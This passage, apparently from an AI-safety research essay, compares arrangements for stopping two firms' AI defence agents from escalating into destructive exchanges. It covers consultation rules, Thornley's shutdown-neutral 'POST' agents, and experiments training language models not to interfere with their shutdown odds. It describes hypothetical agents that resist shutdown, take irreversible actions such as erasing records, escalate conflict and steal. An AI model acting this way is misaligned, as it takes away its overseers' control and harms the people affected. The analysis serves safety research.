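This rule would hardly affect Harrow's agent. It can unblock an address, remove its tracking code and switch off the automatic program, so nothing it does in the first nine weeks is strictly irreversible. The first irreversible act is erasing Linden's records in week ten. A manager might need 20 minutes to understand the alert and decide what to do, but the exchange takes less than a minute. If Harrow's agent waits for an answer and Linden's doesn't, Harrow loses its records before the manager has read the alert. So Harrow has good reason to exempt defensive responses from the rule, and both agents regard everything they do in week ten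 as defensive.

A better rule would also require consultation before any step that reduces the time people will have to decide later. Harrow's agent would have to ask in week eight, before preparing the automatic program, when the manager still has days to think. But the rule works only if whoever writes it knows in advance which steps have this effect, and if the manager refuses a program that would make the firm look safer that week.

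People who can intervene may not do so. Once a conflict has begun, leaders may believe that their AI systems are fighting it better than they could, or that overriding them would give the other side an advantage. Consultation can also fail gradually, for example if an adviser slowly changes the overseer's mind. The consultation rule does little harm to safety, but it slows the agent down, and a firm that is losing will want to suspend it.

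### A long horizon without a wish to keep running

In the arrangements so far, the defence agent is myopic and the foresight comes from elsewhere. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes letting an agent plan far ahead but training it not to care how long it runs. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. Such an agent picks the better of two 60-day runs, but it chooses at random between a 60-day run and a 90-day run, however much more it could achieve in the longer one.

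Real agents are rarely certain how long they will run, so they mostly choose between actions that change the odds of being shut down at different times. Thornley derives a rule called neutrality from POST and some further conditions that competent agents would probably meet. A neutral agent never sacrifices anything to make shutdown more likely at one time and less likely at another. It plans roughly like a person who is certain that nothing can change their risk of dying on any given day. Such a person would still save for next year, but wouldn't pay for a safer car.

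*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports a first attempt to train this behaviour in very simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to neural networks that collect coins on a small grid and to language models. During training, an agent attempts the same task 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts, and its reward falls when it repeats a run length too often. In the grid experiments, an agent that chose the short run in its first two attempts gets 0.9 times the normal reward for another short run and about 1.11 times for a long one. Since the agent can't remember its choices, it does best by choosing between the lengths at random and doing as well as possible within each.

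The researchers then gave two small language models a kind of choice they had not seen in training. In one prompt, the model is writing a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of early shutdown, which would give the speech a score of 4, and a 40% chance of later shutdown, which would give it a score of 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the speech will then score only 3 or 8. Interfering raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises its average score would do it. A neutral agent would leave the chances alone, because interfering lowers the score by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late.

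According to a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training reduced the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, interfering was each model's most likely response to more than half of the 500 prompts. Afterwards, that was true of about 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama. But Llama also became less likely to interfere even when interfering would have improved its work at every run length. The models were only choosing between options in a prompt, and a 30% chance of interfering would still be alarming in a system that ran a firm's defences.

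Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this training reduces performance too much. An agent that chooses at random between a two-step run and a five-step run will often take the short one, even if the long one would earn it a thousand more coins. Thornley answers that competent agents outside training almost never face a choice between fixed lengths, so they won't choose at random. That addresses Thorstad's example, but a neutral agent still turns down opportunities like the mayor's speech, where giving something up for a longer run would have improved its work on average. Thorstad also considers the evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe too weak to justify this loss.

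Whether a neutral agent would prevent the exchange between Harrow and Linden depends on how long it expects to run. Suppose it counts only what happens before its shutdown and treats the odds of shutdown as fixed. A step is worth 2 to it if shutdown comes before week ten, and 2 − 5 = −3 on average if it is still running then. If it puts the chance of an earlier shutdown at 40%, the step is worth −1 and it holds back. If it puts that chance above 60%, it escalates. A firm that replaced its agent every month could therefore make a patient agent behave like a myopic one. Designers could have the agent care about what happens after its shutdown, but that would extend its horizon of concern further.

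Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of continuing to run and earning another $100, or steal $2, with only a 1% chance of continuing and earning the $100. It steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down afterward. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down, which it won't resist, and retraining it to dislike stealing. This is a reasonable remedy for theft but not for an act of war, because retraining the agent can't undo the deaths.

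This arrangement loses more of myopia's intended benefits than the other four. The agent has no reason to give anything up for its own survival, but it can still gain from resources that take years to yield benefits. It could also find a preventive attack worthwhile, or rush to commit to a demand before its rival does.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Safety given up | Foresight gained | How it could fail Harrow |
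|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval | Little, unless approval depends on later results | Whatever the overseer can foresee | Each step looks sensible on its own |
| Separate forecaster | Some, because the forecaster may gain by influencing events | Possibly months, if the forecasts are accurate | The directors ignore the warning, or it leads both firms to arm |
| Safeguards fixed in advance | Little with myopic agents, more with far-sighted ones that respond to cheaper conflict | None about this dispute | Linden has no matching safeguard |
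| Consultation | Little, but the agent responds more slowly | A person's judgement at chosen moments | The exchange takes less than a minute |
| Long horizon, neutral about shutdown | Most, because the agent can still gain from long schemes | The agent's own | The agent expects to shut down before week ten |

Several of these could work together. For example, Harrow could give the forecaster's answers to the overseer, who would then know enough to score each step at −3. But if developers had trained the forecaster on later events, the overseer's approval would carry the forecaster's incentive to influence those events into the defence agent's training. Harrow would do better to use a forecaster trained on sealed forecasts or old disputes, and also to install a less destructive fallback, because only the fallback would still help if nobody foresaw the exchange.

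### If only one firm changes its agent

Suppose Harrow's agent stops taking steps and Linden's carries on. Linden's nine steps make an exchange 45% likely. Harrow gives up the 18 it would have gained, but its expected loss from the exchange falls from 90 to 45. Harrow ends up with −45 instead of −72, so it benefits from holding back even though Linden does better, with −27.

This result depends on Linden's steps doing no harm before week ten. If Linden's agent uses its access to read Harrow's prices, Harrow might lose 4 for each step it leaves unanswered. Harrow would then end up with −81 by holding back and would do better to respond in kind. The two options are equally good when the loss per step is 3. But if both firms hold back, they each end up with 0, and neither gains by escalating first. Each would be willing to restrain its agent if it knew that the other had done the same, so both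 need a way to prove that they have.

Some arrangements depend more than others on what the rival does. A renegotiation program has no effect if the other side doesn't have one. Linden could adopt a surrogate goal alone, but Harrow would have to know about the archive and believe that threatening it would work. If only Harrow's agent has to consult a person, Linden can win by acting quickly. A far-sighted rival can also exploit a myopic agent over many small trades.

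Neutrality creates a weakness in cyber-defence. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so a neutral agent still has a reason to stop an attacker from destroying its servers. But it won't give up anything to stop an attacker from stealing and using the shutdown code. Harrow would have to give the job of protecting the code to someone else.

Even if both firms adopt the same arrangement, their agents may fail to coordinate. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk tested LOLA, the method that accounts for an opponent's learning, in a repeated game where two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Agents from separate training runs often reached an outcome that was worse for both than another available one. This didn't happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. Harrow and Linden could both install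 renegotiation programs and still lose their records if one program proposed freezing the machines for a day and the other proposed disconnecting the two networks.
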